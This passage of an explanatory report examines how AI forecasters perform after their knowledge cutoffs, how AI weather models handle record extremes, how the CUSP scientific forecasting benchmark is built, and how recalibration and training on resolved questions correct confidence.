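| | Multiple choice | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
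| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | True or false | 81.2% | 79.9% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 64.3% |
| | Multiple choice | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |

GPT-3.5 gives the clearest measure of how accuracy declines after a model's cutoff, because everything from 2022 onwards happened after its cutoff. Over the next two years, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points on true-or-false questions and by 1.3 points on multiple choice, though the smaller drop could be noise. The largest drops in the table come around a model's cutoff, such as GPT-4's ten-point drop on multiple choice from 2022 to 2023. But GPT-4's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell faster before its cutoff than after it.

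Newer measurements also find a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, GPT-5.1's Brier score got worse by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on questions from before the cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The models did worse mainly because their training data didn't contain the later answers, so the drop is little evidence of how their forecasting skill changes over time. The cutoffs are also too recent for the study to have tracked either model for several years.

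A model retains some advantage just after its cutoff, because its training data covers the beginning of events that are still unfolding. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excluded questions about events already under way at a model's cutoff, which removed 52 of the 120 questions for DeepSeek V4. Without search, the accuracy of the model's two versions then fell by 7.1 and 10.6 percentage points. The remaining 68 questions are a small sample, but a drop is what we would expect. The advantage must also shrink as those events end and new ones begin.

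The cutoff is also gradual. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models recalled world events from 2015 to 2022 about equally well and those from 2023 to 2025 much less well. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contain less about the final months. *LLMLagBench* (2025) places the limits of Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. Its developer gives the cutoff as January 2025, while the model's output put it at April 2024.

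Developers now replace models so often that few AI forecasters rely on knowledge several years old. According to Ye and colleagues, the knowledge cutoff is the end of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, which most of the best surveyed bots used in spring 2026, and mid-February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When their own test began in March 2026, GPT-5.4's knowledge was six months old and GPT-5.6 Sol's was two weeks old. At that age, a single policy change that the model doesn't know about probably harms its forecasts more than the gradual aging of its knowledge.

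### What search can and cannot repair

Search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but false memories may be harder to repair. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall the outcomes of past questions from the prediction market Polymarket and then to forecast open ones, all without search. For each forecast, the researchers looked at the ten most similar past questions. Forecasts tended to be worse when the model misremembered more of those ten outcomes, and this link was about three times as strong as the one for outcomes the model did not remember at all.

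This is only a correlation, and most of the error is distance from the market price, so a model that rightly disagreed with the market would count as wrong. Still, the result suggests a problem for systems that can search. A model may be less likely to search for information when it has a false memory than when it detects that the information is missing.

Dai and colleagues tested a simple form of search by giving models up to five relevant news articles. More recent articles generally helped, but articles from before Llama 3 8B's cutoff sometimes made its answers worse. Karkar and Chopra later also found that news could hurt. Even with up-to-date articles, accuracy declined over the years. For most models, it declined even when they received the article the question came from, although accuracy was then close to 90%.

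Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal picture of the world was out of date. That may be part of the reason, but a model hardly needs a current picture to find an answer in an article. It seems at least as likely that the later questions were harder or less clear, especially since in late 2024 the researchers changed which models wrote them.

An invented example can show a better reason to doubt that search is enough. For years, a central bank has raised interest rates at 80% of its meetings when inflation was high and at 10% when it was low. Inflation is high half the time. Then a new governor who tolerates inflation takes over, and the bank raises rates at only 30% of meetings when inflation is high. Without search, an AI forecaster trained on the old policy lacks the current inflation rate and always forecasts a 45% chance of a rate increase. With search, it finds the current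 inflation rate and forecasts 80% when inflation is high and 10% when it is low. The table shows the expected Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Under the old policy | Under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| No search, always 45% | 0.2475 | 0.2225 |
| Search with the old rule, 80% or 10% | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Search with the new rule, 30% or 10% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Search halves the forecast error under the old policy, but under the new policy it makes the forecasts worse than those made with no information. The inflation figure is correct, but the forecaster applies a rule to it that no longer holds. Repeating the forecast would not help, because every run would use the same rule.

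Search could also turn up the governor's speeches. A good forecaster would consider them, but it would have to judge how much weight to give them, and many of the articles it finds may come from commentators who still believe in the old rule. The real tariff forecast of April 2025 was difficult for a similar reason. The model could not find out from any article how often a government that has just raised tariffs to 145% raises them again, because there were hardly any comparable cases.

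### Human forecasters at the same breaks

People also forecast badly after such breaks. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, gives a 10% chance that the new governor will really change the policy. For a meeting with high inflation, the forecast chance of a rate rise is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. Each such meeting without a rise multiplies the odds of a new policy by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so the forecast falls to 66%, 51% and 39% after one, two and three of them. With eight meetings a year, half of them at times of high inflation, three such meetings take about nine months. A person who starts from the same 10% can't learn any faster from the outcomes than a machine can.

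Evidence also supports this reply. Top human forecasters have underestimated AI progress for years, just as AI forecasters have, so it would be unfair to hold AI systems to a standard that the best people don't meet.

People can carry what they learn from one forecasting question to the next. A language model's built-in assumptions stay the same until its developer trains it again, so after reading about a new governor for one question, it starts the next with its old assumptions unless the system saves its notes. Many AI forecasters also use the same few models and would all start with the same outdated assumptions. Human forecasters influence one another too, but because their experience differs, at least one of them is more likely to doubt an old assumption early.

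Contests may not show whether this helps people. In the example, the old rule adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score of each question about a meeting with high inflation. If 3 of 100 contest questions involve a break of that size, the average score changes by only 0.0075.

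## Events without precedent in weather and science

Forecasting contests include few unprecedented events, but the weather produces thousands every year. When a place is hotter, colder or windier than in any earlier year on record, researchers can compare the result with forecasts made a few days before. AI models did poorly in the first global study of such records. Two newer studies found that AI forecasts beat physics-based forecasts on record heat and, less reliably, on record wind. They also describe a statistical problem with judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes, which also affects a recent benchmark of scientific advances.

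### Three AI models on record days

A physics-based weather model calculates forecasts from the equations of atmospheric motion. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on several decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes. It produces a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, and on average it is now often more accurate than the physics-based model. When weather goes beyond the historical record for a place, the equations still apply, but the network has no examples of such weather there to draw on.

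According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The researchers defined a record as any value beyond the local extremes of 1979 to 2017. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural limit on how far they can extrapolate.

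### Average and spread

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that the study compared two kinds of forecast. AI models that give a single forecast usually learn by minimizing squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error.

Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 34 °C or 42 °C, with equal probability, and the local record is 40 °C. Forecasting the average, 38 °C, gives a squared error of 16 either way. Forecasting 42 °C gives 0 half the time and 64 the other half, or 32 on average. A network trained on squared error will therefore forecast 38 °C and never predict a record on such days, although a record occurs on half of them. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible future, so it forecasts records about as often as they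 happen, though not always on the right days.

Forecasts for 2020 show this smoothing in two of the three AI models. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted the wind records in each model's forecasts at two days ahead and at ten days, when the possible futures have spread further apart. FuXi's count fell from 1,096 to 38 and GraphCast's from 1,210 to 681, but Pangu-Weather's rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452. For comparison, HRES's count rose from 4,438 to 4,681.

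An ensemble avoids the problem by producing many possible futures, called members. If 25 of 50 members show 42 °C, the forecast chance of a record is 50%. Meteorologists have long run physics-based models this way, and some AI models now produce ensembles too.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 with 64 members and WeatherGen with 56, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble with 50. They used forecasts of air temperature over all land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, because weather services rarely publish raw forecasts.

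| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges in the second column cover the different lead times. The last column divides the number of records that occurred by the sum of the forecast probabilities, so a value above 1 means the ensemble forecast too few records.

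The physics-based ensemble is the overconfident one here. At short lead times, the spread of its members was only 65% to 70% of what it should have been given the size of its errors. In the European heatwave of July 2022, all 50 members forecast temperatures below what London reached, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near it.

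The share of missed records is a poor measure on its own because an ensemble can lower it by forecasting too many records. The corrected ensemble missed as small a share as WeatherNext 2, partly because it forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The Brier score penalizes those false alarms, and on that measure the corrected ensemble did clearly worse than both AI ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. A record temperature that beat the 1979–2017 maximum may therefore have had a local precedent in the training data from 2018 to 2021. Even a true local record may resemble weather elsewhere in the training data, which covers the whole globe.

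The advantage also depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues based the figures above on the operational analysis, the centre's estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Another common choice is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of the centre's model on a coarser grid. The operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records at noon Greenwich time, but worse scores for those at midnight.

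The AI ensembles forecast record-breaking weather at 5,778 weather stations better than the physics-based ensemble did. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for these records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of the records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%. But all three missed a larger share of the station records than of the records in the operational analysis.

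### Judging only the days that broke a record

A missed record looks like proof of a bad forecast, but correct forecasts miss records too. Suppose that on many days the correct forecast has a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, with the usual bell-shaped distribution. Over all these days, the temperature averages 38 °C. Now keep only the days that passed 40 °C, which is one standard deviation above the mean. Their average is

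38 + 2 × (height of the standard bell curve at 1) / (share of the curve above 1) = 38 + 2 × 0.242 / 0.159 = 41.05

The forecast now looks 3 °C too cold, although nothing is wrong with it, because the selection kept only the days that turned out hotter than expected. A higher threshold makes the apparent error larger.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the 38 °C forecast |
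|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.0 °C | 3.0 °C too cold |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C too cold |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C too cold |

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this effect, outcome selection, applies to any correct forecast of the average, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the outcome could have fallen on either side of the threshold. Even perfect AI models would therefore show errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a limit on extrapolation. Adding 3 °C to every forecast would remove the apparent error but raise the average squared error over all days from 4 to 13.

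Selecting only days when a record was set also inflates the share on which the real temperature exceeds every ensemble member. In a correct ensemble of 50, the real temperature behaves like a 51st member, so it is the highest on about 2% of days. Nearly all of those days are among the 16% that pass 40 °C, so even in a perfect ensemble, all the members would be too low on about 12% of the days above 40 °C. WeatherNext 2's 9% to 17% therefore doesn't suggest that its spread is too narrow. The physics-based ensemble's 39% to 45% would be normal only if a correct forecast typically gave these records about a 5% chance, and that ensemble also forecast too few records, which points to a real fault.

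The same calculation makes the station results look worse for AI. A correct ensemble of 64 forecasts would miss half of the records only if each record typically had about a 3% chance of occurring, which seems low for a heatwave three days away. The AI ensembles probably vary too little to cover the possible readings of a single thermometer, because each forecast value describes a grid cell up to 28 km wide.

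### Why HRES did better than the AI models

Outcome selection can't explain why the AI models in the first study did worse than HRES, because it affects a single physics-based run just as much. On days that pass 40 °C, a correct single run still averages 38 °C, since it contains no information about which days will turn out hotter than expected. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on those days would be larger than that of the average forecast, 3.8 °C compared with 3.2 °C, because its own random variation adds to the error. Averaging explains why an AI model forecasts too few records, but not why its errors are larger on the records that occur.

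Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's small errors on record days to its being a single run rather than an average. That explanation seems incomplete, because a correct single run would be warmer than the ensemble's average on about half of these days, and HRES was warmer on more than 80% of them. Either the ensemble was too cold or HRES had extra information, perhaps from its finer grid.

Much of HRES's lead on temperature comes from the choice of dataset used to check the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the days when ERA5 shows a record. The table gives the typical errors for forecasts made two days ahead.

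| Records and data used as truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Heat, operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |
| Wind, ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.60 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| Wind, operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s | 1.53 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

The two heat rows use the same forecasts on the same days, but a different system wins in each. Each system did best against the data closest to what it started from, which was ERA5 for the AI models and the operational analysis for HRES.

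On wind, HRES did better both times, which looks like a real weakness of the AI models, but part of its lead may come from how the cases were selected. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, while ERA5 shows 2,676, and a model that leans towards strong wind has an advantage when only the windiest outcomes count. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead chose cases in which HRES and a given AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5 in all three comparisons, though results against the operational analysis were mixed.

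### Deeper records, false alarms and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI ensembles fail further beyond the record, using forecasts for 2022 made two to ten days ahead. The four ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The records came from 1979 to 2021, so no later training year could provide a local precedent. The team scored the forecasts with a version of the continuous ranked probability score that adds up Brier scores only for thresholds beyond the record. The score includes days when no record was broken, so it penalizes false alarms and avoids selecting cases by their outcome.

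When scored against ERA5, all four models beat the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, by 18% to 34% on record heat and 34% to 41% on record cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For heat, the models' lead grew as temperatures exceeded the old record by a wider margin. When temperatures were two local standard deviations above the old record, the lead was 55% to 62% two days ahead.

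That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Only 28 cases in the whole year went so far beyond the old heat record, and neighboring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied 8.3 times as many cases, so an AI ensemble could improve on it a lot just by giving such extremes less probability. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but it does little to help someone predict how hot a record day will get. For deep cold records, however, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error on the record days themselves.

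The physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in one study and far too many records broken by a wide margin in the other. The studies differ in grid, period and threshold, but the choice of reference data probably matters too. Both use ERA5 to set the record thresholds, and the current physics-based model is systematically warmer or cooler than ERA5 in many places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the AI ensembles' growing lead on heat. When scored against the operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based one at predicting ordinary heat records, though most of them still did better on records broken by wider margins.

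The wind results are weaker even against ERA5. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 16% to 19% at the record threshold, but GenCast-mini did 29% worse. For deep records ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 did about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen still did better. WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied 5.3 times as many of these wind records as occurred, so an AI ensemble can also err by overpredicting extremes.

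Both studies cover a single year, and neither includes rainfall or tropical cyclones. Their results are evidence against a general inability to forecast beyond the record, but they don't show that AI models can extrapolate to every kind of extreme.

### Scientific advances

Weather data include the days when no record was broken, so researchers can correct for outcome selection. This is much harder for scientific advances, because nobody has a complete list of those that could have happened but didn't.

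Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, introduced CUSP, a benchmark of 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are findings published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, such as a one-micrometre-thick film that blocks electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels. The rest are prominent AI papers and new top scores on AI tests. A language model turned the summary of each event into up to four kinds of question: whether a result would be achieved by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, how the model being tested would solve the problem, and in which month the result would appear.

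The table shows the results of six models on events after their knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | Right approach (guessing: 25%) | Right on yes-or-no (guessing: 50%) | Median lateness of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months |
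| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are good at recognizing how an advance might work but poor at judging whether and when it will happen. They also find the models substantially overconfident on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4, for example, stated an average confidence of 70% but was right half the time.

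### Are the dates really too late?

Every dated event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, so the dates have the same problem as the record days. If the dates of a large set of advances will be spread evenly over the next 48 months, and nothing distinguishes one advance from another, the right median forecast for each is 24 months. After a year, a researcher collects the advances that have happened. They took 6 months on average, so the forecast looks 18 months late. The remaining advances will take 30 months on average, so the same forecast will look 6 months early for them. Over the whole set, the errors cancel, because the forecast is an average of 18 months late for a quarter of the advances and 6 months early for the other three quarters.

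This effect could easily produce GPT-5.4's lateness. The data end only seven months after its cutoff, so a typical event, in the middle of that period, came 3.5 months after the cutoff. A median forecast of 10 months would look 6.5 months late, even though it would be exactly right for advances spread evenly over 20 months. CUSP therefore cannot show that GPT-5.4's dates were bad, though they may have been.

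Wu and colleagues add that the models did worse than a simple rule that always predicts the average date of the events after the cutoff. But that rule depends on knowing when the events happened. For GPT-5.4, it places every event in the middle of a seven-month period, so it can't be off by more than about four months. No forecaster could have known in August 2025 that the period would end in March.

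In the experiments with web search, GPT-5.4 was scored on events after its cutoff, on a scale where 1 means the exact month. It scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with search limited to pages from before the cutoff, and 0.75 with unlimited search. Unlimited search can find the publication itself, so even the best possible forecaster would score much higher with it than with limited search. Wu and colleagues nonetheless treat the difference between those two scores as a failure to forecast.

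One test avoids part of the problem because its question was still open when the models answered. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that use computers, was 79.6%. The best score reached 83% in May 2026, earlier than all the models expected. This is only one question, and questions about fast progress resolve first. Still, the models may underestimate the pace of AI progress, since top human and AI forecasters have also done so on questions asked in advance.

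Two findings about dates don't depend on the selection. First, the models' dates clustered around a few months whatever the question was about, with many of Llama 3.3's in the middle of 2025. Second, GPT-4o's average date was February 2028 and Llama 3.3's was July 2025, even though their cutoffs are only two months apart and they dated largely the same events. At least one of them must have been badly wrong, but we can't tell which from CUSP.

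### The altered questions

If every yes-or-no question described something that happened, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model alter the claims and labeled the altered versions "no". For the thin film, the language model raised the required 70 decibels to 75. Altered questions make up 57% of the total.

A good forecaster could easily score about 50% on such pairs. Suppose it gives the film a 62% chance of reaching 70 decibels and a 55% chance of reaching 75. Both estimates may be reasonable, and the harder target has the lower one. But because both are above 50%, the forecaster answers "yes" to both questions and gets one right and one wrong. GPT-5.4 similarly answered "yes" to 64% of the original questions and 60% of the altered ones. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to over 90% of both and GPT-OSS-20B to about 20%. These two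 models do lean strongly towards one answer, but the scores near 50% are weak evidence about whether the models can tell likely advances from unlikely ones.

Some of the "no" labels are also doubtful. A second language model checked each alteration and was told to use only the paper's summary. It passed the alteration if the summary no longer directly supported the claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is false. One summary reports that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the supporting oxide in certain catalysts, including metal nanoparticles. The altered question limits this to particles below 2 nanometres. If the finding holds for nanoparticles in general, it also holds for the smallest ones, so the right answer may well be "yes". Human reviewers mostly agreed with the checker, but they applied the same criteria.

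Unlimited web search can test the labels, because a model that finds the paper should be able to answer almost every question. With search, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 95.6% of the time and named the exact month of almost half the events, so it evidently found many of the papers. But it answered only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and nearly all the errors were on altered questions. Its Brier score was about 0.02 on the original questions and about 0.5 on the altered ones, where it did worse than without search.

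Either faulty labels or a model that overlooks the alteration would produce this pattern. In at least one published example, the model clearly made a mistake. Asked whether any system would reach 90% on a programming test by June 2025, GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85% and answered "yes" because it considered further progress likely, although it could have looked up whether any system had reached 90%. Nobody can say how many of the errors were made by the models without checking the altered claims against the full papers and the rest of the literature. The models' overconfidence on these questions is also uncertain, because each wrong label makes a confident, correct answer look like a confident error.

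On a sample of 100 events, all about AI, people given the same background material from before the events answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the questions can be predicted to some extent, but the sample was small, and a higher AI test score is easier to verify than a claim about catalysts. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. They were supposed to skip any they recognized, but a vague memory of how good AI systems had become would still have helped. GPT-4o is also by far the oldest kind of system that anyone would now use for forecasting, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

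### Choosing between approaches

The results on choosing an approach are the most solid part of CUSP. The published paper shows which approach worked, so these questions don't need invented "no" answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 3.8 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones, so it was probably not just remembering the papers. But it may have used clues in the wording, because the right answer came from a real summary and the three wrong ones from a language model. The questions also assume that someone will succeed, which a forecaster usually doesn't know.

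On these questions, overconfidence depended strongly on the model. The table covers all events, including those before the cutoffs.

| Model | Average confidence | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 81.9% | +3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 72.4% | −1 point |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2% | 59.4% | +32 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 53.0% | +35 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 47.1% | +37 points |
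| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 43.4% | +39 points |

Outcome selection cannot explain these differences, because all six models answered the same kind of question and two of them were well calibrated. The other four stated roughly the same confidence as GPT-5.4 but were right much less often.

The models did worse when they had to propose an approach without a list of options. GPT-5.4's proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching the researchers' method, but about 6 for technical detail. These scores are rough because a language model assigned them, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of human experts. A proposal that differs from the published method might also work. Still, a detailed and plausible plan was little evidence that the model had predicted the researchers' method.

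## Correcting confidence with past outcomes

When choosing between approaches, four of the six models in CUSP were right much less often than their stated confidence implied. Anyone with a record of a model's past forecasts and their outcomes can use it to correct later forecasts. Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities with a rule fitted to that record, without changing the model. A developer can also use the outcomes to train the model, or to decide how much weight to give its forecast relative to a market price. These methods have improved forecasts in tests, most of them backtests, but they work only as long as future errors resemble past ones.

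### Platt scaling

The most common rule, Platt scaling, works with log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 95% forecast has odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, 2.94. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back into a probability:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−new log-odds))

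With a = 0.6 and b = 0, the log-odds of a 95% forecast fall from 2.94 to 1.77, which lowers the forecast to about 85%. A 5% forecast rises to about 15%. Any a between 0 and 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which helps an overconfident system, while any a above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%, which helps an underconfident one.

| Stated probability | After scaling with a = 0.6 | After scaling with a = 1.73 |
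|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 62% | 81% |
| 85% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 85% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.97% |

The number b moves all forecasts in one direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.4, for example, 50% becomes 40% and 80% becomes 73%. A negative b would suit a system that gives too much probability to whatever the question asks about, as most models in OptimismBench did.

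To find a and b, a developer collects resolved questions and picks the two values that would have given the old forecasts the best average logarithmic score. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the method can repair calibration but can't fix a poor ranking of events.

Metaculus tried correcting the confidence of bots' forecasts from its contests in the first half of 2025. The Brier score improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.00052) and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. If every yes-or-no forecast had been off by the same amount and the correction had removed the whole error, that error would have been about 13 percentage points (0.126² ≈ 0.016). The bots made their forecasts live, but Metaculus corrected them afterwards. During a contest, a bot could only have used a correction fitted to earlier questions and might have gained less.

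### A system that was too cautious

The value of a shows whether the original forecasts were too bold or too cautious, which a better score after recalibration does not. The Bridgewater system uses Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = √3 ≈ 1.73, so its correction moves forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues took this value from a 2022 paper on combining experts' forecasts to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. In hindsight, a value of 2.27 would have given the best score, so the system was too cautious on these questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was also too cautious, with a best value of 1.72.

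Alur and colleagues also tested corrections fitted to data. The plain average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 on the 498 questions. The table shows the scores after each kind of correction.

| Correction | Fitted to the same set of questions | Fitted to a different set |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Any rising curve (isotonic regression) | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| A straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

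In the middle column, the rule for each question comes from all the other questions in the set, so no forecast helped to correct itself. Even so, Platt scaling lost about half of its benefit when the rule came from a different set of questions. The rising curve, which can take almost any shape, lost six sevenths of its benefit, probably because it had fitted peculiarities of the old questions. The fixed value of √3 scored 0.1076 and needed no fitting at all. (That is also the score of the whole system, so the supervisor may account for a little of the gain.)

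Alur and colleagues also give two examples of hedging, which are less convincing than these scores. In one, the model calculated that a corporate bond index had risen in about 61% of past months and forecast a 60% chance of a rise. That is close to the base rate, and it looks too cautious only because the index did rise. In the other, the model lowered the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would keep his world record from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The period included the Paris Olympics, when a record is more likely than usual to be broken, so 97% may have been about right.

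Moving a forecast further from 50% makes it less accurate whenever the forecast was already on the wrong side of 50%. If an event forecast at 40% happens, correcting the forecast to 33% worsens the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45. Whether the correction helps on average depends on how often such events happen. Raising 60% to 67% improves the expected Brier score only if more than about 63% of these events happen, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

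A correction that helps one model may do nothing for another. Murphy found no statistically clear gain from Platt scaling when his agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling improved the agent's result on a 100-point version of the Brier score by 1.48 points when the agent did not see a crowd forecast and by 0.72 when it did. Those gains would lower a Brier score of 0.10 by about 0.009 and 0.005. The gain was smaller with the crowd forecast probably because that forecast was already well calibrated, which left less to correct.

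### What a cap saves and what it costs

Capping is a cruder correction. With a limit of 97%, the system lowers every forecast above 97% to 97% and raises every forecast below 3% to 3%. This limits the damage from gross errors such as a misread date. The table shows the cap's effect under the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100 as in the Metaculus contests.

| Forecast before the cap | Points saved if the event does not happen | Points lost if it does | The cap pays if more than this share of such forecasts fail |
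|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 41 | 1.0 | 1 in 41 |
| 99% | 110 | 2.0 | 1 in 55 |
| 99.9% | 340 | 2.9 | 1 in 116 |
| 99.99% | 570 | 3.0 | 1 in 189 |

Capping a 99.9% forecast at 97% saves 100 × ln(0.03 / 0.001) = 340 points if the forecast is wrong and loses 100 × ln(0.999 / 0.97) = 2.9 points if it is right. A system whose 99.9% forecasts fail only one time in a thousand scores worse on average with the cap. But if it misreads even 1% of its questions badly enough to be near-certain of the wrong answer, the cap raises its average score.

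The case for capping confidence is weaker under the Brier score, where the penalty for a wrong forecast is at most 1. Lowering forecasts from 99.9% to 97% then improves the average score only if more than about one in 65 of them turn out wrong.

In Metaculus' fall 2025 survey, 38% of the prize winners capped their forecasts. Among the winners, capping correlated with the score more strongly than any other feature did (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). Developers who cap may also be more careful in other ways, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect that capping itself helps.

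A cap matters more for a system that pushes its forecasts toward 0% or 100%. With a = 1.73, a mistaken 95% forecast becomes 99.4%, and the loss grows from 300 to 511 points. A 97% cap would reduce that loss to 351. However, a cap doesn't correct ordinary overconfidence. If a system's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, a 97% cap leaves them unchanged.

### Training on questions with known answers

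Recalibration changes only the final number, whereas training can also improve the research and reasoning behind it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes such training for a small open model, OpenForecaster-8B.

To create training questions, one language model read about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote up to three questions about each, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a certain date. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, chose the best one per article and removed hints that gave away the answer. About 52,000 of 745,000 questions remained. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training a model on the unfiltered questions made it worse.

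The next step is to restrict what the model can read, so that training doesn't reward it for finding a leaked answer instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues used an archive of monthly news snapshots and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the question resolved. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) instead gives models news summaries or a tool for looking up revisions of Wikipedia pages.

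The model then answers each question several times, each time naming its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. Another language model compares the guesses with the known outcome. Each attempt earns one point for a right guess, plus a form of the Brier score in which higher is better:

score = 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right

score = −q² if the guess is wrong

If the guess has probability c of being right, the expected score for a stated confidence q is 2cq − q². This is highest when q equals c, so the rule is proper. The training program then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.

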